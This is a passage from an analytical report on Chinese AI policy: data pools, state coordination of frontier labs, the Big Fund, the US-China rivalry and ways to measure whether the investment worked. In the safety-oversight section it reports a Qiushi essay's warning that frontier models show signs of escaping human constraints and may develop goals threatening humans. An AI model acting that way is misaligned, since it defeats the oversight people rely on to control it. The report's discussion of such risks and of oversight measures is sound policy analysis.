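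The main danger is that the owner shuts out rivals. Chen and Dong describe the case of Ningbo Senpu, which had exclusive rights to sell a money broker's real-time bond-trading data. Shanghai's market regulator penalised the company after it set a minimum purchase of 700,000 yuan and made customers buy more than they needed. An operator with both data and chips could similarly supply its best data only to customers who also rent its chips, or give a laboratory it partly owns a dataset six months before anyone else.

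This would be hard to prevent under Chinese competition law. Before regulators can punish abuse of dominance, they normally have to define a market and show that the company dominates it. Chen and Dong argue that this is difficult with large models, which combine several markets and change quickly. Whether companies have to report a merger depends on their turnover, so a developer that gives its model away may fall below the threshold even if it controls important data. Chen and Dong would have regulators consider control of data and computing power in merger reviews, and study the market before a violation occurs.

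Regulators might also require a dominant company to share data essential to its competitors, though security rules may forbid this. Chen and Dong oppose a general duty to open models or data because it would give developers less reason to invest. They point to the American telephone monopoly AT&T, which paid for the research at Bell Labs that produced the transistor. After the government broke up the company in 1984, the laboratory's budget fell sharply. This argument is reasonable for private companies that pay for their own research, but much weaker for a state operator that gets its data from public bodies and buys its chips with public money.

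If the National Data Administration ran the pool, it could also end up judging its own access rules, because Chinese agencies are supposed to check whether their policies harm competition but mostly do the reviews themselves. Chen and Dong want the market regulator to take part in these reviews, and small companies and research institutes to help monitor them.

Keeping all the data in one store also creates a single point of failure. Suppose any store has a 2 percent chance of a serious leak each year. With ten separate stores, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent, but each leak exposes about a tenth of the data. With one store, the chance is 2 percent, but a leak exposes everything. The average loss is the same, but a single leak does far more damage, and attackers have more reason to target a larger store. A mistake in a shared dataset can also affect every model trained on it.

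A common corpus could help or hurt competition. Chen and Dong complain that China's leading models already differ little in basic functions such as writing and translation, and sharing a corpus could make them more alike. But a public pool might allow a start-up that cannot buy data from a platform company to enter a market it otherwise could not. Much depends on whether the start-up gets the same data as the operator's favoured laboratory, at the same price and on the same day.

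A public funder can get most of the benefits of coordination without joint control. It can pay for the national catalogue, let anyone download public text, and negotiate fixed-fee licences with publishers. Hospitals can keep their records and give approved teams access. Robot and video data may have to be stored beside the chips because of its size. In that case, the funder should require the same open booking and neutral queue as at any large training site.

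## Deciding how far to coordinate frontier development nationally

National coordination of frontier development would go beyond sharing chips and data, because the state would also influence which models developers train and who trains them. The Chinese policy for this is the whole-nation system (新型举国体制), under which the state directs companies, laboratories and funds towards one strategic goal. MERICS's *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization* describes how Xi Jinping revived this idea from the planned economy to steer companies towards breakthroughs in fields such as AI. The older version relied on state institutes and the army, whereas the new one has to work through companies that the state mostly doesn't own.

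### Five degrees of state direction

The table runs from the least state direction to the most. Contracts can change the details, especially on ownership.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to train | Who pays | Who owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Each company | Each company | Each company |
| Challenge tenders | The state sets the task, teams choose the method | The state and the team | Usually the team |
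| Minority shareholdings | The company's management | All shareholders, including the state | The company |
| Consortium around a state laboratory | The laboratory and its partners | The state, with partners supplying staff or chips | The partners, by agreement |
| One merged national laboratory | The government | The government | The state |

China has tried the first four. In July 2023 the government chose Baidu, Huawei, Qihoo 360, China Mobile, iFlytek and Alibaba to develop national standards for large language models under Shanghai AI Laboratory. The industry ministry's tasks for computing centres are challenge tenders. Shanghai announced its own challenge tenders in April 2025, covering fields such as robotics and brain-inspired AI, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025).

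*Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* (Johnson, 2025) explains that a 2025 plan requires companies in major state projects to contribute intellectual property to national pools and accept centralised arbitration. A company with a valuable training method might therefore prefer to sell the state some shares rather than bid for a tender that could bring these obligations.

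Shareholdings rank above tenders because they last longer and cover the whole company, but a small stake may give the state less influence than a well-written tender. After the first round, the National AI Industry Investment Fund directly held only 0.28 percent of DeepSeek. The United States has considered a similar arrangement. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理*, writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5 percent of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government.

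In 2023, Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 proposed a consortium that would pair a large technology company with a key research institute to create China's "Microsoft + OpenAI", according to ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’*. Beijing's city government has a looser partnership, in which it opens public datasets to selected companies and expects the stronger ones to share computing power and technology. MERICS doubts that rivals will share these willingly.

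China has not merged its large-model developers into a single national laboratory, and such a merger would be the hardest arrangement to reverse. A ministry can revise a standard or let a tender expire, but breaking up a merged laboratory would mean rebuilding companies that had lost their staff and customers.

### The case for a national programme

In March 2023, about three months after ChatGPT appeared, Zhu Songchun asked China to give general AI the status of "Two Bombs, One Satellite" (两弹一星), the Mao-era programme that produced missiles and China's atomic bomb in 1964, hydrogen bomb in 1967 and first satellite in 1970. Zhu compared general AI's influence to that of an atomic bomb in information technology. He said China would have an "ace in the hole" if it got there first, and he wanted a national plan for research, industry and funding. Zhu directs the Beijing Institute for General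 Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two ministries support and which could expect a large role in any such plan.

A year later, Zhang Yunquan used the same comparison to argue for a sovereign base model, one built with China's own resources. He took the idea of sovereign AI from Nvidia, which would profit from selling chips to governments that want to build their own models.

Their argument can take the following form:

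1. A country without its own leading model risks foreign pressure, because such models affect its military, political and economic strength.
2. Training one takes more computing power than a single Chinese developer can easily obtain.
3. Competition spreads the available chips over many similar models.
4. China has little time to catch up.
5. The state can pool resources and get quick results, as it did with the bombs and the satellite.

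Therefore, the state should concentrate chips, staff and money on a few teams.

The third premise had good support in 2023. MERICS counts 79 Chinese foundation models by May of that year and reports that many more followed, often built on American designs. Kou Gang, a professor and political adviser, complained that the institutions imitated and competed with one another more than they cooperated, which he called a waste for basic research. But he also wanted the state to nurture new market-oriented companies to break up monopolies, so he wasn't asking for a single team. The premise has weakened since because many companies have stopped training base models.

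The first premise is a reason to have a strong domestic model, but it doesn't settle who should build it. DeepSeek already supplies one, built by Chinese staff, though it has relied on American chips. Whether the second premise holds depends on the size of the training run. A platform company with 10,000 H800s could pretrain a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro in about a month, and only much larger runs would require pooling compute. Zhang worried in 2024 that the window would soon close, but private laboratories came close to the frontier within about two years without a national programme.

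Zhang changed his proposal after DeepSeek's success. In Huanqiu's *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势* (2025), he credited the company with reaching a world-class level on modest computing power, but said this also exposed China's shortage of advanced facilities. He compared a cluster of 100,000 H100s at the US company xAI with China's largest publicly reported centre, which had about a thirtieth of its computing power. He now wanted the state to concentrate resources on leading model companies and have them build an open sovereign model. He also wanted officials to reject any new AI computing centre that failed a test of whether it could train or run large models. That test is probably the most useful part of the proposal, because a city can apply it without choosing a national champion.

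### How well the nuclear analogy fits

Zhang was mainly discussing supercomputers and AI chips when he asked for teams like those of "Two Bombs, One Satellite", and the analogy works better for chips than for models. In Global Times' *Political advisor proposes establishing national team to address China's supercomputing bottleneck* (2024), he proposed bringing experts and major chipmakers together to set standards and select the best technical route for chips.

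| | Bombs and satellite | AI chips | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed, and already achieved abroad | Match Nvidia, which keeps improving | Changes often, and experts disagree about it |
| Customer | The state | AI companies | Companies and the public |
| Chinese rivals | None | Several | Fifteen or more developers |
| Proof of success | An explosion or a signal from orbit | Training runs that finish at a reasonable cost | Tests and usage, which may disagree |

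Developers' main goal for their models has changed several times since 2021, when they competed on the number of parameters. That year the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, with ten times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, and in April 2022 a group including BAAI and Alibaba reached 14.5 trillion with BaGuaLu. According to *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), interest in size faded after DeepMind's Chinchilla showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. Reasoning became the main goal in 2024, followed by agents. A five-year programme that set a parameter target in 2021 could have met it within a year and still missed the later advances.

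Zhu himself said in January 2025 that general AI did not follow a single path, though he agreed that the hundred-model war had wasted resources, according to Yuan (2025), in *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. His definition of general AI requires a system that can complete unlimited tasks, find tasks for itself and act on its own values, and his institute's test for it draws on tests of infant development. Liu Qingfeng instead used GPT-4 as his standard. The weapons scientists had agreed on what counted as a bomb, even though they disagreed about designs. Zhu and Liu had such different standards that a national programme under one would have paid for very different work from a programme under the other.

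The state was also the only customer for the bombs, so nobody had to sell them at a profit. An AI developer learns from its users, and their payments help to fund the next model. A laboratory that served only the state would lose most of this feedback and income. The analogy is closer for a secret military model, where the state is the only customer, but such a model would justify a much smaller programme than Zhu's.

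Even the nuclear programme tried several approaches. In 1965 different theory groups looked for a workable hydrogen bomb design, and Yu Min's group found one. In a Party journal article, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, Yang Jianlei (2026) argues that the whole-nation system can prevent low-level duplication and protect long, risky research. These aims can conflict, because risky research needs several attempts and an official trying to eliminate duplication may cancel the one that would have worked.

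### What competition buys

Suppose five teams each have a 20 percent chance of finding a better way to train models. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. To do better, a merged team would have to be more than three times as likely to succeed as any one of them. But if three of the five copy the other two, there are only two independent attempts, and the chance falls to 36 percent. A merged team with a 40 percent chance would then be the better investment.

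The value of competition therefore depends on how different the teams are. Zhu thought most participants in the hundred-model war were rushing out imitations. DeepSeek is the best counterexample, since its GRPO method spread to other developers. Funders can look for such differences, for example by asking applicants which of their experiments nobody else is running.

Competition has no advantage if every team is too small. If a method works only on 100,000 chips and each of five teams has 20,000, all five may fail. This is the best argument for coordination, but it requires evidence that the method needs that many chips. A funder should ask to see gains at several smaller scales before merging the teams' budgets.

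Officials also have to know which companies to merge. The six that the government chose for the 2023 standards group included neither DeepSeek, which Liang founded that month, nor Moonshot, which was a few months old. Officials wanted established companies to write standards, and DeepSeek had nothing to show yet, so these omissions don't prove that they chose badly. But if they had used the same list to allocate most of the country's AI chips, two of its most successful laboratories might have received none.

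A large state project can also be hard to manage. In April 2022, BAAI had to deal with plagiarism in a 200-page review of large models that had nearly 100 co-authors. Ding and Xiao report that more than ten sections contained copied text, and suggest that the institute may have struggled to coordinate so many people. One bad literature review is weak evidence about model training, but checking everyone's work would be harder in a merged laboratory.

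Talented researchers may not want to join a national AI laboratory. Yang Zhilin co-founded Recurrent AI, which worked with Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory on the PanGu-α model, and later started Moonshot. Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led WuDao, co-founded Zhipu. Johnson reports that in 2025 the investment company Shanda recruited Dai Jifeng, another Tsinghua academic, to build a general AI venture. These cases probably exaggerate the trend, because founders attract more attention than researchers who stay in public institutes, but they show that leading researchers have attractive alternatives. In the 1960s the state could assign scientists to the weapons programme, but a national laboratory would have to compete with companies that offer shares and more freedom.

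### State-led and private models compared

| Model | Date | Parameters | Main funders or developers | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University, Recurrent AI | Huawei continued the Pangu series |
| WuDao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion | BAAI, with Tsinghua and Alibaba | Related GLM research continued at Zhipu |
| Peng Cheng Mind | 2023 | 200 billion | Peng Cheng Laboratory | Open release, few well-known users |
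| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | Liang's hedge fund | Became the base for R1, which other companies adapted |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | About 1 trillion | Alibaba | Alibaba sells access through its cloud |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's investors | Open release |

Parameter counts are a poor measure of these models. WuDao 2.0 was a family of separate models for language, images and other tasks, although news reports described it as one system. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the version with 1.75 trillion parameters. Zhou Li reports that Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its parameters at a time.

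Training compute gives a better comparison where developers have published enough information. PanGu-α's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, about one token for every five parameters. The run used roughly 6 × 10²² FLOP, about a fifth of GPT-3's total, and Ding and Xiao treat the run as evidence that limited computing power held back some Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3 used about 55 times as much compute as PanGu-α and trained on 400 tokens per active parameter. If Kimi K3 trained on as much text as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its pretraining took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 300 times PanGu-α's total.

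The private models do better in these comparisons partly because they are newer. Alibaba's PLUG, released in the same month as PanGu-α, is a fairer match. Alibaba had planned to train it for 120 days on 128 Nvidia A100s but stopped after 35. PanGu-α used nearly twice as much compute. In 2021, therefore, a consortium that included a state laboratory trained a model with more compute than one of China's richest technology companies chose to use.

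The state-led projects also did work that companies had little reason to do. Only three of the 26 Chinese models in Ding and Xiao's sample, including PanGu-α, explicitly reported training without Nvidia chips. Peng Cheng Laboratory lent Ascend chips to Baidu for ERNIE 3.0 Titan and built Peng Cheng Mind with Huawei's MindSpore software. These projects gave engineers experience with domestic hardware even when the resulting model had few users.

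The private models have a much better record of later use, but they aren't entirely separate from the state-led ones. Zhipu's GLM series grew out of research at Tsinghua and BAAI, and Moonshot's founder had worked on a state-backed project. Liu Zhiyang, Liu Jianyi and Zheng Ruoyu (2025), in *大模型经济*, also credit the government with helping DeepSeek, first through research subsidies, open data and computing infrastructure, and later by encouraging public bodies to use its models. The later help is more plausibly important, because DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster with a hedge fund behind it and so probably depended less on early subsidies than most start-ups did.

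Liu Zhiyang and colleagues conclude that neither the market nor the state is enough alone. They think companies acting separately may not build a system that survives a crisis, while a government cannot react fast enough to new technology or motivate as many inventors as the market can. The records support a version of this in which the state and the market were most useful at different times. State laboratories were most useful before ChatGPT, when private investors had little interest in large models. Once private money arrived, companies could usually train and improve models faster than state laboratories could.

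### The chip fund as a precedent

The state semiconductor fund, often called the Big Fund, has bought stakes in chip companies since 2014. It backed SMIC, which manufactured the advanced processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023 despite US export controls. It also helped establish Yangtze Memory, which became a serious producer of the memory chips used in phones and computers. Private investors might have financed some of this, but chip factories are expensive and take years to pay back.

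The fund's management was less successful. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained its head, Ding Wenwu, and several people connected with the company that managed its investments. China also still trails the international leaders in AI chips.

The fund is not solely responsible for SMIC's progress or for the remaining gap. Export controls gave Huawei a strong reason to buy from SMIC, but they also denied SMIC the best manufacturing equipment. Nobody knows how the industry would have developed under the same controls but without the fund.

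A failure in Wuhan suggests that leaving chip projects to local governments can be worse. Hongxin Semiconductor started there in 2017 with support from a district government and plans to invest about 128 billion yuan. It collapsed in 2020 without making chips commercially. The Big Fund had not invested in it. A national investor with good engineers might have recognised that the founders lacked the experience for such a project.

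Johnson writes in the June article that Chinese official sources credit the whole-nation system with progress in chips, COVID vaccines and lunar exploration. Those sources have an obvious interest in doing so. The three examples also have steadier goals than frontier AI, where a model may have a better competitor within months, while a chip factory stays useful for many years. The fund is therefore a good precedent for patient investment in chips and manufacturing equipment, but a weaker one for a fund that chooses a winning model. The corruption risk would apply to both.

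### How Beijing's direction changed in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI development should make full use of the whole-nation system. The industry ministry met on 3 June to turn this into policy, with plans to coordinate general and industry models, expand computing power, set standards and guide investment towards AI. Johnson saw this as the start of a mobilisation in which private companies would increasingly have to serve state goals in return for support.

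Some evidence from 2025 points that way. In April, when the government introduced a law to promote private business, state media presented DeepSeek as an example of the innovative companies that could receive strategic financing. Johnson predicted that companies like DeepSeek would share data, follow public procurement standards and coordinate their research with state priorities, but a company that accepts state money does not necessarily accept all three duties.

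By late 2026 the state had gained more influence over chips and finance than over model design. Beijing had encouraged the platform companies to buy domestic chips, and state investors had played a much larger part in DeepSeek's second funding round than in its first. Yet most of DeepSeek's investors had no voting rights, and new companies were still entering the field. In its manufacturing guidance, the government also assumes there will be several general models. Johnson was right that the state would become more involved, but it has not merged the laboratories or given them a single research plan.

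The state can have considerable influence over a laboratory without formally controlling it. If an official asks a laboratory to move a project to Ascend chips, the laboratory can refuse, but it may need the same government's approval for a data centre or want a state fund to join its next financing round. Moving the project could require several times as many chip-hours, and their cost would not appear in a budget that records only the state's shareholding.

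### General AI or wider use?

How much coordination Beijing wants depends partly on its goals for AI. Johnson argues that it is a mistake to call its policy application-first. In the October article, he traces official interest in general AI from the State Council's 2017 plan, through Xi's 2018 call for scientists to explore the frontier, to Beijing's 2023 measures on "new paths" towards general AI. He believes the leadership considers frontier research and wide use equally necessary, because use brings growth and political support while research brings independence.

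Much of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term 通用人工智能 can mean either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or general-purpose AI. According to CSET's translation of Yuan's interview, Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable system, which need not resemble human thinking. Johnson generally translates the term as AGI. One of Johnson's examples is a 2023 contest in Wuhu where more than 300 teams competed on "innovation applications", which sounds more like general-purpose AI than an attempt to match the human mind.

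Johnson also reads the August 2025 AI Plus plan as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark, although the plan's numerical targets are for adoption of devices and agents. The five-year plan does support the claim that research remains on the agenda, because it promises to explore paths to general AI, though without a date or budget.

Companies can be more ambitious than the state. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal, and Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Wu may be an exception, since jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies generally take AGI seriously but not superintelligence.

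Most likely, Beijing funds some research into general AI but judges officials mainly on adoption. Wider adoption needs reliable models, common standards and cheap computing power, none of which requires a national laboratory. If the leadership decides to race for general AI, the first clear sign will probably be a budget with a deadline and a responsible agency, which would be much stronger evidence than new speeches about seizing the initiative.

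### What coordination could do to the rivalry with the United States

Zhang wanted a sovereign model to protect China from sanctions, but a state programme could attract more sanctions. In early 2025 the US government added Zhipu and BAAI to its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending them US technology. A merged national laboratory would be an easier target, and listing it would affect every team inside.

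Johnson's June article argues that export controls often depend on separating civilian users from military ones, which becomes difficult when companies share computing power, research and state funding. Washington might respond by restricting whole groups of Chinese companies. But the United States has also restricted private Chinese companies' access to chips, so staying independent gives them only limited protection.

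Coordination might also make an international agreement on AI easier, because a government that controls its laboratories can promise more on their behalf. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Trump said the next day that they had agreed to some "joint guardrails" for AI. Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's brief account added little detail. Any agreement on training would need inspectors or some other way to check compliance, and a secret national programme would make checking harder.

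In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan (2026) blames rivalry for weakening trust between the major powers. Qing criticises countries that use export controls and exclusive groups to divide the AI industry, and says this has held back cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The criticism is clearly aimed at the United States, but a Chinese programme presented as a new atomic bomb project could damage trust in the same way.

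### What it could do to safety oversight

Qing Yuan also warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from human expectations and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan describes these risks as too large for any one country to manage, but does not ask developers to slow down. jacquesthibs cites Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Other readers may see the essay as the journal's own view.

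*Qiushi*'s website then published *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), which focuses on remedies. It recommends safety red lines, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control, while leaving companies room to experiment. Because broad agreement will take time, it suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. That may build trust, but countries would learn little about each other's most capable models by cooperating on flood warnings.

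A merged laboratory would make some oversight easier. Inspectors would have one set of training records to check, and no domestic competitor could gain an advantage by skipping a safety test. However, the government would be judging its own project, and officials who had promised success might be reluctant to stop it. Outside researchers would also have fewer independent models to compare with the laboratory's.

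In his 2024 proposal, Zhou Hongyi described general models as a contest of "national destiny", but he also worried about whether humans could control very strong AI. Yu reports that Zhou wanted the state to develop standards for evaluating model safety and companies to build safety into development from the start. The industry ministry took up a similar idea in June 2025, with safeguards at each stage of development. Its examples included detecting synthetic media and setting ethical rules, which do more to prevent misuse than a loss of control.

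Common standards could provide much of the oversight that *Qiushi* recommends without merging developers. The state could require developers above a certain amount of training compute to report serious incidents, keep training logs and let independent testers examine models before release. It would need to apply the same rules to state laboratories. Mandatory testing would impose the same delay on every Chinese competitor, though standards alone would not remove the pressure to release models quickly.

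### Choosing how far to go

For frontier models, a public funder has good reason to support common standards and challenge tenders, which can fill gaps in the market while leaving developers free to try different methods. Minority shareholdings make sense if a promising laboratory lacks private money, but DeepSeek did not lack it in 2026. If the state invests anyway, it should decide beforehand whether it wants a financial return, a more secure supply or influence over research, because these goals can lead to different demands on the company.

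A consortium is better suited to developing software that makes domestic chips usable, because several companies need the same tools but none wants to pay for the others to use them. It might also be justified for a very large model if smaller experiments show that the method works and no single developer can obtain enough chips. Justifying a merged laboratory would require even stronger evidence that its goal will remain stable over several years of planning and that private developers are unable or unwilling to pursue it.

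The funder should also plan for the possibility that the consortium fails. The consortium agreement can set a date for independent tests, end the funding if the model fails them, and let each partner leave with a copy of the model and the training code. Otherwise, the partners may continue a weak project because they would lose everything they had contributed if they left.

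## Checking whether the investment has worked

An independent test can lead to a failing consortium losing its funding only if the partners agree beforehand what it will measure. The same is true of tests for data centres and voucher schemes. Each kind of investment needs its own test, because a laboratory can train an excellent model while a nearby computing centre is half empty.

| Test | Measure | Latest figure | Main weakness |
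|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the best US models | Months since a US model reached the same score | 2 to 8 months for leading 2026 releases | Depends heavily on the benchmarks |
| Use of computing centres | Busy chip-hours as a share of installed chip-hours | 20–30% at many centres; no dependable national average | New centres take time to fill |
| Revenue against spending | Sales of model services against yearly costs | $10.7 billion in sales and $139 billion in investment for 2026 | Equipment lasts for years |
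| Domestic training | Share of training compute on Chinese chips | Probably under half for frontier models | Rises if foreign chips run out |
| Access for smaller developers | Price and waiting time for a standard job | Best open model costs about 60% as much as the closed leader | Cheap models do not supply chips |

### Distance from the best US models

Analysts usually express this gap as a lag in months, counted from the date when a publicly available US model first scored at least as well as the Chinese model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that keeps the same scale over time. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's parameters on 4 November. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because it grows daily until someone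 releases a better open model. A fair comparison therefore uses each model's lag at release, which was 95 days for Kimi K3 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

A lag can also be calculated from a growth rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models can. The task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, so a 1.74-fold gap is a lag of about 4.4 months.

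The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compares AI models using a statistical method from exam design. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro an ability score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4-Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving. V4-Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

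DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro only two months behind. The difference comes largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek picked the ones it reported, whereas CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests with private questions, which are harder to train on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

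Easy tests also hide differences between models. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Zhipu's model scored between 95 and 99 percent on three sets of mathematics problems, close to GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Percentage gaps are especially misleading near the top of a scale. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. But if one model scores 98 percent and another scores 92, the lower-scoring model makes four times as many mistakes.

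Harder tests solve that problem, but each generation of models needs new ones. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, scored models on the tests of their period and set the best result to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek-V3 almost caught up with OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. By then, OpenAI had already released o1, and the competition had shifted to reasoning.

Public scores also leave out models that laboratories have not released. If a US laboratory releases a model four months after finishing it and a Chinese laboratory waits one month, the real lag is three months longer than the lag between their releases. Most of these comparisons are between open and closed models, so they also leave out closed Chinese models.

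If a developer achieves a short lag through distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, the lag doesn't show that the developer could have got there alone. *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cites Anthropic's count of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which Anthropic attributed to at least three large Chinese developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from US models.

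Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges doesn't establish how much Chinese laboratories depend on distillation. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.1 percent of V4-Pro's pretraining text. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but it would be a very large set of examples for post-training. Changes in the lag behind US models will provide better evidence. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on distillation, the lag should lengthen as US developers get better at blocking it.

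| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 2 months at release |
| Epoch AI, a research group | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyberattack skills | 4 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all subjects | 8 months |

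Cyberattack skills should be assessed separately because governments test them most carefully. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint US-UK test, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top US models. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, did much better. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as a US model from June. This implies a lag of four or five months, more than twice Raschka's figure for the same model. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different index, on which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model.

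Four to eight months is therefore the safer estimate of the lag for 2026, and two months is the optimistic one until someone runs private tests of general ability on K3.1 Pro. The gap has probably narrowed. Mahmood (2026), in testimony to Congress, cited an earlier Epoch AI average of seven months since 2023. Whether the lag should matter to a funder depends on what it paid for. For example, a city that subsidised AI in its hospitals can learn little from Kimi's rank about whether the subsidy worked. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told the same hearing that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence.

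### Empty halls and scarce chips

An operator can choose which of several measures of utilisation to report. Suppose a centre buys 10,000 chips and has power for 8,000. Customers rent 5,000 of them and keep those busy 60 percent of the time, so on average 3,000 chips are working at any moment. The operator can truthfully report that customers rent 63 percent of its powered chips, though only 30 percent of the chips it bought are working. A funder should ask for the second figure. At the higher server price used earlier, the hardware costs 36 yuan per hour of chip use if it runs constantly and 120 yuan if it is busy 30 percent of the time.

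Wang reports that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects and that many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, though this range is not a national average. Everlyn and colleagues call the belief that "China is empty" a lazy assumption and think the market has gone largely unmeasured. Their building-by-building count in gigawatts is good evidence of capacity, but it doesn't measure how much the chips are used.

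Data centres are normally partly empty when capacity is growing quickly. *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026), a newsletter article on a large data-centre company, puts the time to fill a new hall at 12 months. If every hall in the country filled steadily over a year, and capacity grew 177 percent a year as China's AI computing capacity recently did, the average hall would be only 63 percent full even if none had failed. Being 20 to 30 percent full is therefore a bad sign for a centre that opened two years ago, but may be normal for one that opened in the spring.

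The largest buyers cannot get enough chips. Sean's *Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports that Alibaba's AI cloud business grew 53 percent in its latest reported quarter, but that its chief executive expects growth of perhaps 30 to 45 percent until the company's own chips ship. Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, calls the coexistence of surplus and shortage "the real problem" in Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). The experts in that article describe mismatches by chip model, time and region.

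Data centres can sit idle for different reasons. A centre full of older chips may be of no use to a laboratory that needs thousands of new ones working together. A remote site may have good chips but no customers who know how to use them. Other sites have customers but no electricity. *China Mobile AI Cards* (Sean, 2026) reports that only 13.6 percent of China Mobile's 2026 AI projects were running in November, mainly because they were waiting for substations. A hall may also be empty because its chips never arrived. VNET, another data-centre company, has 330 megawatts of capacity not yet in use, enough for about 330,000 chips at one kilowatt each, including cooling.

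The remedies differ as well. Compute vouchers can bring customers to a remote centre, but they don't help if a centre lacks a substation or its chips are too old for training. In November 2026 an official Communist Party publication warned against investing in data centres without enough demand, Radar Digital reports. The warning applies best to the remote centres. A site waiting for power doesn't lack demand, and cancelling the project could waste chips that already have buyers.

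High utilisation can also be misleading, because subsidies can raise it. A better measure is the share of a centre's chip-hours that unrelated customers buy at full price.

### Revenue against spending

Radar Digital puts Chinese model revenue for 2026 at $10.7 billion, less than 8 percent of the $139 billion investment forecast. The investment figure originated with Rhodium Group. The source of the revenue figure is less clear, and its meaning depends on whether it covers only subscriptions and access fees or also chip rental and advertising.

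CAISI puts the 2025 revenue of Zhipu, one of the laboratories, at $105 million and reports that it had doubled every year since 2022. If it doubled again, Zhipu would earn about 2 percent of the $10.7 billion. Most of the total must therefore come from other companies, probably the platforms, whose accounts combine model services with everything else they sell.

The comparison shows that customers are far from paying for the build-out, but it exaggerates the shortfall because it sets one year's sales against the full cost of equipment that will last several years. If 70 percent of the money buys servers that last four years and the rest buys buildings that last twenty, the equipment and buildings from 2025 and 2026 would cost about $39 billion a year. Sales of $10.7 billion would cover 27 percent of that. Electricity and salaries would add to the cost. The 70 percent share is a guess, but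 any reasonable split gives a gap that is still large, though much smaller than thirteen to one.

When prices fall, revenue from AI models understates their benefit. Wang reports that the hundred-model war cut the price of model access by more than 90 percent. At DeepSeek-V2's price of 1 yuan per million tokens, the 2,000 trillion tokens that CAICT expected public clouds to process in 2025 would have brought in only 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. Users may gain a great deal from a service even if its developer earns almost nothing from it. Model revenue also misses gains in other businesses. If a better model helps Tencent sell advertisements, for example, the gain is counted as advertising revenue.

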